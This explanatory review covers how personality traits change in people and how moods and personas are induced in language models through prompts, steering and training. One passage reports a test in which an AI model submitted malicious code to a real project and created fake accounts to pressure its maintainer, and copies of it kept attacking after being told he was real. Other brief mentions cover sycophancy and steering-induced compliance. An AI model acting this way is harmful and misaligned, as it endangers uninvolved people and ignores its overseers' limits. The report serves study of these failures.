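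The drugs reduced the average symptom by 0.20 on the log-odds scale. The standard deviation of the effects across symptoms was 0.18, nearly as large as the average. For a new symptom of a similar kind, the predicted 95% range runs from a reduction of 0.58 to an increase of 0.17. Six symptoms that psychiatrists regard as the core of depression, including low mood, guilt and loss of interest in work and activities, improved by about 0.38, and the other 11 by 0.11. This division accounted for half the variation in effect between symptoms.

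Some of the unevenness very likely comes from direct effects of the drug. SSRIs can cause insomnia, poor appetite and sexual problems, all of which are on the Hamilton scale. The same drug can therefore improve a patient's mood and worsen their sleep score. Researchers have also seen these side effects in healthy volunteers, who were not depressed.

However, the model used by Gilbert and colleagues gives every symptom the same loading. If low mood has a higher loading than weight loss, a drug that relieved only depression would reduce low mood more, and this would appear in the model as an uneven effect. The core symptoms probably have higher loadings, since other researchers selected them to measure the severity of depression as a single dimension. But their loadings would have to average more than three times the others' to explain the whole difference. The trials are therefore clear evidence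 that the effects were uneven, but weaker evidence that they were out of proportion to the loadings. The analysis also left out patients who stopped treatment before six weeks, some because of side effects, which weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

### Even change without a common cause

If all the PEACH facets had risen by 0.40, the results would have fitted the latent-trait model. But people who wanted to look improved in general could also have produced those results. They would probably exaggerate most on the items with the highest loadings, and in an invariance test that exaggeration would look like a change in the trait.

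People differ in how favourably they describe themselves overall. McCrae and Costa (2008), in *Empirical and Theoretical Status of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, note that people who call themselves "remarkable" or "flawless" also tend to rate themselves as more extraverted and more open. To find out whether extraversion and openness really go together, they analysed self-ratings and observers' ratings of the same 532 adults. Within each set of ratings, people who scored high on one trait tended to score high on the other, but the two sets agreed only weakly on who scored high on both. This suggests that the link comes largely from the person doing the rating. A programme that made people think better of themselves could therefore raise several scores at once.

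*The effects of a personality intervention on satisfaction in 10 domains* (2023) reports that people's life satisfaction rose during a three-month digital-coaching programme, and that this rise was associated with changes in their traits. Perhaps becoming more sociable made them happier with their friendships, but people who had only started to see themselves and their lives more favourably would give the same answers.

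Uneven change is more reassuring in one respect. PEACH users who only wanted to look more extraverted would also have had reason to claim more energy and assertiveness, but users mostly didn't report these increases. Researchers could test more directly whether people are only trying to look better by including items that describe a trait's drawbacks, such as an extravert talking too much or finding it hard to spend an evening alone. Agreement with these items should rise if a programme really raises extraversion, but stay the same or fall if people only want to look better.

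VanderWeele and Vansteelandt accept that passing their test once proves little. They would have some confidence in a single cause if the answers kept changing in proportion across many different treatments and outcomes. A drug, a course of therapy and a smartphone app have very different side effects, so if all three changed the items of a neuroticism inventory in the same proportions, the trait would be the most obvious thing they had in common. Participants' wish to look improved could still explain the pattern, unless people who knew the participants saw it too.

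### Interventions that change several things at once

Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that psychologists may never get the clean experiments they need. Their interventions are fat-handed, meaning that they change several variables at once, and are also likely to be "soft". A hard intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts off its usual causes, as when an engineer fixes a thermostat at 20 degrees. A soft intervention only adds another influence to the existing ones. For example, someone on a coaching programme still has the same job, family and temperament, which all continue to affect how outgoing she is.

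Researchers can learn a good deal from a soft intervention, which shifts a trait without fully controlling it, if they assign it at random. The problem is more serious when the intervention also affects the outcome by another route. Suppose a programme raises extraversion by 0.4 on average and friendships by 0.2. If it affects friendships only through extraversion, each unit of extraversion adds half a unit of friendship. But if the whole increase in friendships comes from introducing participants to one another, extraversion contributes nothing. The two averages are the same in both cases, so researchers can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

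Good studies check for side effects by measuring mood and self-esteem as well as traits. But psychologists measure these with questionnaires too, and the questionnaires overlap. For example, an item about feeling secure and comfortable with oneself counts towards neuroticism in the PEACH inventory, but would fit just as well in a measure of self-esteem. So even after a large trial, researchers may not know how many things their programme changed.

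One reply is that several imperfect interventions may together reveal what a single one can't. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* combines the results of interventions on different variables to work out which variables directly affect others, and applies the method to data on people's attitudes to eating meat. Invariant causal prediction looks for variables whose relation to an outcome stays the same under different interventions, on the reasoning that real causes keep working the same way when circumstances change. The experimenter doesn't need to know everything each intervention changed, but the method assumes that no intervention acts directly on the outcome. A sufficiently broad intervention may violate that assumption.

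Another reply is that psychologists don't have to rely on experiments alone. *Causal inference Principles unifying experimental and observational accounts* (2025) argues that observational data can also support causal claims. But observational studies need their own assumptions, usually that nobody has overlooked an important common cause, and personality researchers often disagree about whether that is true.

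Eronen's objection applies most strongly to claims about what a trait does. A therapist can test whether a treatment helps by randomising patients and comparing the groups, without knowing whether it works through neuroticism, self-esteem or both. But a researcher who says that lower neuroticism prevents relapse needs to know which of these the treatment works through.

### Facets that go together across people but not within one person

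The loadings in an invariance test come largely from differences between people. Borsboom and his co-authors warned that patterns found across people may not describe how one person changes.

Facets of a trait can correlate across people without changing together when a person changes. McCrae and Costa estimate that about half the variation in trait scores is genetic, and cite evidence that facets correlate partly because the same genes influence them. If some genes make people both sociable and assertive, those genes are a common cause of differences in extraversion, and the two facets will correlate across the population. But a coaching programme doesn't change anyone's genes, so it can raise one facet and leave the other where it was.

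The opposite mistake is also possible, because the facets can change evenly in the group averages without changing evenly in any individual. If a third of the participants raised their sociability by 1.2 standard deviations, another third raised their assertiveness by as much, and the rest raised their energy by as much, each facet would rise by 0.40 on average. The averages would pass the intercept step, although nobody's extraversion changed as a whole. Researchers might notice at the second step that the facets now correlate less strongly, but only in a fairly large sample.

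Eronen adds that psychologists can realistically hold other influences constant only by comparing groups. To learn about individuals, researchers would have to measure each facet many times in the same person, before, during and after a programme. They could then see whether that person's assertiveness rose in the weeks after their sociability did. PEACH measured the full set of facets only three times.

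### The Five-Factor Theory reply

McCrae and Costa can accept most of the findings about coaching and still deny that anyone's personality traits changed. Their Five-Factor Theory distinguishes "basic tendencies", which include traits, from "characteristic adaptations", such as habits, attitudes, skills and self-image. According to the theory, traits have biological causes and influence the adaptations, but the adaptations don't influence traits. In their example, a woman smiles at strangers because she was born agreeable and grew up in America, where people do that.

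On this theory, a shy man who completes a coaching programme has new habits and a new self-image, but the same disposition. That fits the PEACH results well, because habits change when people practise them, so sociability should rise even if assertiveness doesn't. The theory would also explain why the introverts who acted extraverted for a week felt tired and less like themselves.

*Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* traces the claim that experience doesn't affect traits to research showing how stable traits are despite years of experience. Twin and adoption studies also found that growing up in the same family does little to make children alike. McCrae and Costa found that age differences in personality were much the same in China and the United States, although many of the Chinese participants had lived through the Cultural Revolution.

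This evidence is weaker against deliberate change than it seems, because most people in long-term studies never joined a programme to alter their personality, and a trait that stays the same when nobody tries to change it may still be changeable. McCrae and Costa themselves wrote that their position rested mostly on "a conspicuous lack of compelling evidence" for environmental effects. They wrote this in 2008, before most of the coaching trials and before Roberts and his colleagues combined 207 studies of treatment.

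The reply also weakens the evidence that traits are stable and heritable, which comes largely from personality inventories. If inventory scores can rise by half a standard deviation while the trait stays the same, they depend on habits and self-image as well as on the trait. A defender can reasonably answer that habits normally follow from traits, so an inventory measures traits well enough until somebody deliberately trains a habit. But then before-and-after scores can't show whether a trait changed.

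The theory accepts that illness and other biological influences can alter traits, so an antidepressant might lower neuroticism itself. According to *If Gordon Allport was right*, the theory attributes change to biological maturation "or other processes that affect the brain". Therapists could answer that psychotherapy, like all learning, also affects the brain. If the theory counts that as a biological influence, no therapy trial could contradict it. The theory is testable only if it rules out trait changes caused by experience.

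Several results would count against that stricter version. One is a programme without drugs that changed unpractised facets as much as practised ones. Another is change that lasted for years after people stopped practising and moved to a new job or city, because an unchanged disposition should gradually bring back the old habits. New acquaintances who knew nothing about the programme would also have to notice the difference. PEACH users who wanted to be more extraverted had kept their gains a year later, but nobody knows how many were still practising.

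Paroxetine and cognitive therapy could be compared more directly, because both changed neuroticism and extraversion scores in the trial by Tang and colleagues. According to the strict theory, only the drug could have changed the traits themselves, while the therapy changed how patients thought and behaved. The drug's effects on the inventory items should then follow the items' loadings on each trait more closely than the therapy's effects do. Tang and colleagues reported total scores for each trait, which can't show whether that happened.

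## Experiments that induce moods and traits in language models

A personality inventory is only text, so researchers can put it to a language model as easily as to a person. The model works from a context, which contains its instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier answers. It computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, adds one to the context and repeats the process. The calculation runs through many layers, each producing long lists of numbers called activations. It also depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training. Researchers who want a model to sound anxious or extraverted can change any of the three:

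| Manipulation | What researchers change | How long the change can last |
|---|---|---|
| Mood text or persona instruction | The context | As long as the text stays in the context |
| Activation steering | The activations, by adding a direction to them | As long as researchers keep adding it |
| Further training | The weights | Until someone trains the model again or restores the old weights |

Text can lose its influence on a model while it is still in the context. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which persona instructions, which tell a model to answer as a character with given traits, had weaker effects as conversations went on.

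An "angry" model in these experiments is one that has an angry scene in its context or produces angry text. The experiments don't show whether the model feels anything.

### Distressing stories and relaxation text

*Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2023) describes an early mood induction experiment. According to *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the experiment showed that induced anxiety increased exploration and bias in decision tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs.

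In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an anxiety questionnaire. Distressing stories raised the model's scores, and relaxation text then lowered them.

Giving a model a distressing story and then getting anxious answers resembles the experiment in which a sad film raised students' neuroticism scores, but it is weaker evidence of a changed state. The story is still in the context when the model computes each answer, and anxious answers are a likely continuation of it. The model could give them even if the story had no effect on how it handled an unrelated task, so researchers have to test it on such a task to find out.

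### Induced emotion in a gambling game

Ho and colleagues used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player makes 100 choices from four decks. Two decks pay $100 per choice, but their large penalties make players lose money in the long run. The other two pay $50 per choice and leave players with a net gain. When De Vries and colleagues gave people this task in 2008, happy players improved sharply early in the game and sad players improved more gradually.

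Ho and colleagues induced an emotion by having the model write a short scene that would evoke it, without naming the emotion. They left the scene in the context for the whole game. As a manipulation check, six models rated the emotion's pleasantness and arousal, 40 times each for happiness, sadness, anger and anxiety. The ratings fell roughly where people place these emotions. The main experiment left out two models that did not separate anger from sadness. But a model that rates a scene it has just written may only be labelling the emotion in the text, as it could for anyone's story.

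The four remaining models were fairly small, with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Each played in three versions. One saw only a record of past results, another also wrote out its reasoning, and the third kept short notes on strategy. There were 18 games for each combination of version and emotion, and the payoffs were the same across emotions.

On average, the emotions did not reliably change how often the models chose the good decks. However, with 18 games on each side, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least nearly one standard deviation. Moderate effects in particular models could easily have been missed.

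Anger did have some effects, but they differed between models. In the version given only past results, it reduced the number of different decks that two Qwen models tried in the first ten rounds (d = −0.85 and −0.87), while the estimates for the GPT and Llama models were in the opposite direction (d = 0.33 and 0.56). Anger also made one of the Qwen models settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier (d = −1.29, p = .0003), but made the GPT model settle later (d = 0.85). The Qwen result is too strong to dismiss as chance, even among a dozen combinations of model and version. Still, anger is unlikely to have a general effect on persistence, since it acted in opposite directions in these two models.

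Ho and colleagues also found that, after a bad start to the game, the GPT model that kept strategy notes recovered less over the next 20 rounds if its context contained an angry scene. They interpret this as lower sensitivity to penalties, but the pattern was significant only in that model. Overall, the emotion ratings shifted in every model, but decisions shifted in a few and in no consistent direction.

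### Emotional messages from users

In ordinary use, emotional text mostly comes from the user. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a short sentence such as "I feel like crying over this mess" before unchanged test questions. They tried six emotions on six sets of questions, covering mathematics, medicine, reading, general reasoning, common sense and social situations.

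The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems answered correctly. The ranges cover the six emotions. In the last column, the researchers reworded the question itself.

| Model | No emotion | Emotional sentence first | Question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0 | 94.6 to 95.4 | 88.4 to 93.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7 | 92.9 to 94.9 | 87.0 to 92.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0 | 94.6 to 95.1 | 87.2 to 93.3 |
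| Qwen3 | 93.9 | 93.7 to 94.2 | 86.7 to 92.7 |

An emotional sentence changed accuracy by less than half a point in three of the models and by up to 1.8 points in the fourth. Rewording the question lowered accuracy in every case, by as much as 7.8 points. Someone who compared an emotionally reworded question with the original could therefore mistake the effect of rewording for an effect of emotion.

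Stronger wording, such as "extremely" sad instead of "very" sad, made little further difference on medical questions. Sentences written by graduate students had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o. The effects varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could improve one model's performance and worsen another's.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to pick an emotion for each question. Its choices did at least as well as the average fixed emotion, and often better, which suggests that the differences between emotions were not all noise. They compared the program with fixed emotions and with no emotion, but not with a program that picks from six neutral sentences, so varied wording alone might explain the result. They also collected no self-ratings from the models, so their results concern only behaviour.

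Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, found larger effects on writing. They asked people to get GPT-4o to draft a public statement about an unsafe toy, then to request two improvements. A random quarter of the participants had to praise the model, others had to blame it or show anger, and the rest stayed neutral. Four raters who didn't know the groups scored the improvement from 1 to 5:

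| Tone of the requests | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Praise | 3.70 |
| Anger | 3.53 |
| Blame | 3.32 |
| Neutral | 2.84 |

Praise beat the neutral tone by about 0.7 standard deviations and anger beat it by about 0.5, but the difference for blame was not significant. The effect of tone remained after adjusting for message length, but participants wrote their own messages, and someone who is praising or scolding may also explain better what to change. The researchers excluded 64 of the 200 participants for not following the instructions, mostly after they had done the task. The comparisons between pairs of tones also seem to treat two ratings from the same person as independent, which would make the p-values too small. In a second task, an ethical dilemma, the overall differences between the groups fell just short of significance.

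*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that joyful and encouraging prompts made GPT-4o mini give more positive feedback on arguments, poems and mathematics. The effect was consistent only when GPT-4o mini had written the prompts. The evidence is weak because the same model judged the feedback and there were no significance tests.

### Self-ratings compared with internal probes

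People's mood ratings are hard to check against anything internal, but researchers can read a language model's activations directly. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether a model's rating of its own state matches a measurement of that state taken from its activations.

They built a probe for each of four states: happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity. For happiness, a model answered neutral questions once when instructed to be happy and again when instructed to be sad. The difference between its average activations in the two conditions, after some scaling, gave a direction. The probe score for any later response measures how far its activations lie along that direction.

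Eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights then each had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. After every turn, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model to rate how happy it was "right now" from 0 to 9, and asked the same about the other states. They left these questions and answers out of the continuing conversation, so neither could affect later turns.

Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the probe scores for the same states fell. Both rose only for impulsivity. The table shows how closely ratings and probe scores matched within turns, measured as how many standard deviations higher the rating was for each standard deviation increase in the probe score. The ranges cover the averages for the four states.

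| Where the researchers read the probe | Association with the rating |
|---|---|
| The response before the rating question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| The start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| The start of the next response in the real conversation, with no rating question | −0.02 to 0.04 |

Asking for the rating altered the model's activations, moving the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last response moved it just as far, so the mention of feelings did not cause the shift. The rating is therefore weak evidence of the model's state before the question, which is what the researcher wants to know.

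Adding or subtracting the probe direction changed the ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, in the expected direction, so the ratings are not arbitrary. But they are not specific to each state, because the rating matched its own probe better than the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and picking probes at random would give about eight. A model's ratings of itself also rose and fell with its ratings of the user, almost as much as with its ratings of "the assistant". Larger models' ratings did not match the state before the question any better.

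The probes may measure only the emotional tone of the text. The closer match after the question may arise partly because the activations at that point already contain the number the model is about to give.

These results count against reading small differences in self-ratings as differences in an internal state, but they are less of a problem for strong inductions. Martorell and Bianchi told the models to respond in the happiest way possible, or gave the corresponding instruction for another state, and compared the probe scores with those under the opposite instruction. The median difference was 2.0 to 6.7 standard deviations, depending on the state. A distressing story might shift the activations as much, and the self-rating along with them. Martorell and Bianchi did not collect self-ratings in their test, so it can't show whether the ratings and probe scores would agree.

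### Persona instructions that change answers but not behaviour

Han and colleagues tested whether a persona instruction changes what a model does as well as how it describes itself. They told 12 models to be agreeable, or to be good at regulating themselves, and worded each instruction in three ways. The models then filled in questionnaires and did a behavioural task.

Agreeable people should give in more easily to others. In the first task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. The second task measured risk-taking by having the model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, some of which carried penalties.

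| Persona | Coefficient for the matching questionnaire score | Coefficient for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (giving in to the user) |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

The coefficients show how well each score predicts whether the persona was in use. An increase of one standard deviation in a questionnaire score multiplies the odds of the persona being in use by about 37 (a coefficient of 3.6), while the same increase in a behavioural score multiplies them by only 1.4 (a coefficient of 0.32).

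Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the persona instructions consist of trait words and inventories use similar ones, whereas the dilemmas don't mention agreeableness. Even in people, broad traits predict particular behaviours poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20. If that figure applied to changes in a trait, raising agreeableness by two standard deviations would raise giving in by only 0.4 standard deviations. Han's largest estimate, 0.32, is not far below that, although the estimates for other wordings were close to zero.

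The instructions also changed traits they did not target. The self-regulation persona was a fat-handed intervention, in the terms used for human experiments, because it showed up even more clearly in conscientiousness scores (4.2 to 4.8) than in self-regulation scores.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, most of the same researchers (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more specific questionnaire would do better. They wrote questions about the exact behaviour in each task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully. They based these on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory in which people's intentions predict what they do. Eleven models answered the questions and did the tasks, either in one conversation or in two separate ones. The researchers varied the random seed, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the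 start) and the temperature (which controls how random the answers are), and calculated correlations within each model.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one conversation and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting confidence accurately | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to the user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
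| Risk-taking with cards | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Associating social groups with stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Models that declared an intention to resist the user's opinion tended to do so while the questionnaire was still in the context, but in a new conversation their stated intention no longer predicted their behavior. The most likely explanation is that the model's earlier answers worked as a weak instruction, which lasted only as long as they stayed in the context. For confidence, most of the link between answers and behavior remained in a new conversation. On the stereotype task, models that declared a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more bias, whether or not the questionnaire was in the context.

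Big Five scores predicted nothing even within one conversation. Three of the 88 correlations were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of the three were in the wrong direction.

Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models 30 character descriptions to use as personas. Self-reports became more consistent from one conversation to another in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But none of the nine models that lacked a reliable positive link between self-reports and behaviour across conversations gained one, and the average correlation for confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had a positive link with or without personas, so the gap between self-reports and behaviour isn't universal.

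*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 items about things that language models do, such as agreeing too readily, refusing too often and adding unrequested detail. Self-report again failed to match behaviour, except for wordiness. This makes it less likely that the earlier mismatch arose because human questionnaires contain questions about parties and belongings.

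### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering avoids one weakness of persona instructions, because nothing in the context tells the model which answer to give. Researchers find a direction in the activations that goes with a trait, multiply it by a chosen strength and add it while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for such directions in Llama 3.3 70B. The model first answered a 50-item Big Five inventory as each of 406 fictional characters. It then answered unrelated questions in character while the researchers recorded its activations. Regressing the characters' scores on these activations gave one direction per trait in each layer.

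In a test of the extraversion direction, the model picked the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half extraverted and half introverted. As the direction's strength went from negative to positive, the model's choices moved in steps from introverted to extraverted. If the strength is too far below or above zero, the model writes gibberish.

When the prompt also described the model's character as an extravert, the model picked extraverted statements regardless of the steering. Steering also barely changed open-ended answers, such as those about a difficult decision, though Frising and Balcells judged this by reading the answers rather than scoring them. Five of the ten statements in the successful test came from the inventory they had used to find the direction, so the test was close to the material they started from.

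Their steering may have been too limited. They added the direction only at the last word fragment of the prompt, while a character description can affect the whole calculation. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, added directions at every word fragment and got much larger effects on open-ended text. They also used the same model and tasks to compare steering with instructions and further training.

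The table gives their results for emotions in Llama 3.1 8B. For open-ended text, the model described its feelings, made up memories or completed ambiguous stories, and GPT-4o labelled the emotion. For self-report, the model picked its current emotion from a list. GPT-4o also rated coherence from 1 to 5, and the unaltered model scored 4.7.

| Manipulation | Open-ended text with the intended emotion | Self-reports with the intended emotion | Coherence |
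|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.3 |
| Steering in two middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% | 3.9 |
| Steering in all layers | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.0 |
| Training on emotional sentences | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.3 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 57.8% | 34.0% | 3.8 |

Steering in all layers produced emotional text nearly three quarters of the time, but the matching self-report only 1.7% of the time. Han and colleagues found the reverse, that self-reports changed and behaviour didn't. Random picks from a short list would have matched more often than 1.7%, so this kind of steering probably disrupted the multiple-choice task itself. Whatever the cause, a researcher who had used only the self-report would have concluded that the manipulation failed.

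For extraversion, steering in a few layers matched or beat the best instructions on two measures other than the inventory: what the model wrote it would do in described situations, and the style of its writing. Both are closer to behaviour than a questionnaire is, but the first still measures what the model says it would do rather than what it does.

Steering also had side effects. Steering towards joy made the model more likely to comply with requests it should refuse and less likely to correct false statements in a question. Steering towards anger made its language more toxic but made it less likely to leak private information. Steering towards agreeableness made it agree more with stereotypes.

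Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, show that a manipulation can change a model's activations more than its answers. They gave models the 60 items of a Big Five inventory and asked which trait each item measured. In Llama 3 8B, they then set the units that responded most to one trait to extreme values. For some traits, a probe's prediction from the activations switched to the intended trait in more than 80% of cases. The model's answers switched to the intended trait in about half of cases at best, and sometimes switched to an unintended one. Because the model was classifying items rather than describing itself, the result concerns how it handles trait concepts, not its personality.

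### How far the effects of further training spread

Prompts and steering affect a model only while researchers apply them, because they don't change its weights. Training changes the weights, so its effect carries over to every new conversation. It then matters whether a change learned from one kind of example appears in other kinds of situation.

The ordinary training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant already changes its questionnaire scores. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after this training. The assistants scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and most of their scores varied less when the researchers repeated the questions. But the scores of such assistants did not predict their behaviour.

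Training aimed at a single trait had a similar result in the comparison by Banayeeanzade and colleagues. Models trained towards extraversion or introversion changed strongly on the inventory but much less in the described situations and in their writing style. Training on emotional sentences had the opposite effect, changing open-ended text more than self-reports. The difference may come from the training material, since in both cases the models changed most on the task that most resembled it. The trait material consisted of statements that someone with or without the trait would endorse, which are much like inventory items, while the emotion material consisted of everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone.

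Training can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. In Han's experiment, an instruction to adopt an agreeable persona had no consistent effect on sycophancy. Training may therefore change behaviour that an instruction doesn't, although the two studies used different models and tests. Frising and Balcells cite work by Betley and colleagues in which training models on a narrow task made them misbehave well beyond that task.

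Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested which kinds of training improve behaviour beyond the tasks trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), they trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although giving good advice is a different task from behaving well. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on cases that resembled the test improved test scores, but separate audits found no improvement.

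That last result is like a coaching programme that raises sociability and leaves assertiveness where it was.

Success of the first kind seems to be the exception. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a developer's summary of experience, not an experiment, but developers have access to the weights and the training data, so they can try far more than an outside researcher can with a persona instruction.

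## Which human designs and limits apply to language models

Human participants cause much of the difficulty in studies of trait change. They differ from one another before the study begins, often join when they are doing worse than usual, sometimes drop out, and remember the first questionnaire when they fill in the second. Researchers who work with language models avoid most of these problems, but they still have to work out which part of a manipulation had the effect, and they face some difficulties that don't arise with people.

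| Design used with people | Closest equivalent for a language model | What happens to its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Copies of one model in every condition | Differences between participants disappear |
| Before-and-after measurement | The same questions in separate contexts, with and without the manipulation | Practice, the passage of time and most regression to the mean disappear |
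| Placebo control | A similar text without the trait, or a random steering direction | Doubt about what the placebo itself does carries over |
| Group given another trait | A text, direction or training set for that trait | Side effects on other traits carry over |
| Hidden aim | A manipulation that doesn't name the trait | Guessing the aim carries over; instructions that state the desired answer are a new problem |
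| Informant report | Raters who see the output but not the condition | Old impressions disappear; raters' biases carry over |
| Follow-up | Long conversations, or new kinds of task after training | Drop-out disappears |
| Item-level analysis | Many answers to each item, each in a fresh context | Direct effects on items carry over; answers that aren't independent become a much bigger problem |

### Identical copies and fresh contexts

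Random assignment makes two groups of people similar on average. With a language model, researchers can run the same weights in both conditions, so the model is identical before the manipulation. They should still randomise the materials, because if they write only one text about an extravert and one placebo text, a difference in the answers may come from a quirk of those two texts. It is safer to write many of each and pick among them at random.

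A before-and-after comparison is also simpler with language models. One copy of the model answers the personality inventory with the trait text in its context, another answers without it, and neither has seen the questions before. Regression to the mean is a problem only if researchers select on a noisy score, for instance by testing a manipulation on the ten prompts where the model happened to score lowest on extraversion.

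Carry-over from one condition to the next disappears for the same reason. Students who spent a week acting introverted were still affected by it when they began their extraverted week, but text from one context has no effect in another. Martorell and Bianchi used this separation to ask six questions after every turn of a conversation, each in its own branch, so that no answer could influence the others.

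The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used copies in a similar way to investigate a security incident. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reports that this caused no real-world harm (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the test.

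Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They took the summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating this. Some copies of the model then continued the task, with simulated replies in place of the internet, while others answered questions about the planned attack.

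After about four additions, the copies that answered questions stated more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The copies that continued the task attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This experiment would be very hard to do with people, since saying that an action would hurt a stranger may itself make a person hold back. Here, the copies of the model that acted had never been asked the question. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. But this gap between statements and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

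Copies of a model may also help with a problem from the paroxetine trial, where researchers could not tell whether the drug lowered neuroticism directly or by relieving depression. Researchers can record the activations that a trait text produces in one copy and add them to a second copy that never saw the text. If the second copy's behaviour changes as much as the first's, those activations are probably enough to produce the effect. But the side effects of steering suggest that the activations may contain more than the trait.

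### Placebo texts and texts about another trait

A placebo tablet controls for the effects of patients' expectations. Experiments that use text to give a language model a trait also need a placebo, whether or not the model expects anything, because any added text can change its answers. A description of a person, whatever their traits, may lead the model to answer as someone with friends and hobbies instead of as an assistant. A good placebo text therefore describes a person in the same length and tone as the trait text but leaves out the trait.

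A control text that leaves out only the trait is hard to write. If a text about an extravert is paired with one about someone's flat and journey to work, the model may still infer personality from details such as a crowded train or a tidy kitchen.

In activation steering, the equivalent of a placebo is a random direction of the same size. Martorell and Bianchi steered two small Llama models along directions for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity, and along 20 random directions. In four of the eight combinations of model and state, the intended direction changed the self-rating more than any random direction did. In the other four, at least one random direction changed it as much, so a change in the rating was not good evidence that the intended direction represented the state.

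A group given another trait can rule out a general shift towards favourable self-description, which a neutral placebo can't. If a text about conscientiousness raises extraversion scores as much as a text about extraversion does, both texts have probably caused such a shift. Researchers can see this spillover only if they also measure the other traits. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Martorell and Bianchi tested, ratings of happiness were much more closely related to the internal measure of interest (0.77) than to the internal measure of happiness (0.10).

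### How one changed detail alters the rest

An instruction can also change details that it doesn't mention. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed this when they tested whether a model could predict how people respond to prices. They told GPT-4o mini that it was a customer looking at one of 40 products, at one of 11 prices from zero to twice the usual price, and collected 50 answers for each combination.

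The researchers first had the model fill in facts that the prompt had left blank. When the product's price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's previous purchase and for a competing product, and a longer time until the product expired. These are reasonable guesses about real shops, because expensive shops charge more for most things, but they spoil an experiment in which only the price should differ. Among about 1,000 people who answered the same questions, willingness to buy fell as the price rose, but in the model's answers it rose at first and then fell.

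Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is priced at $5" can mean two things:

- Someone set the price to $5 and changed nothing else: P(purchase | do(price = 5)).
- The price happens to be $5, which is a clue to everything that usually goes with it: P(purchase | price = 5).

The word "do" marks an intervention. If the question about an intervention and the question about clues have different correct answers, no model, however capable, can get both right from the same prompt. Models learn mostly from records of what occurred together, so they are likely to answer the question about clues.

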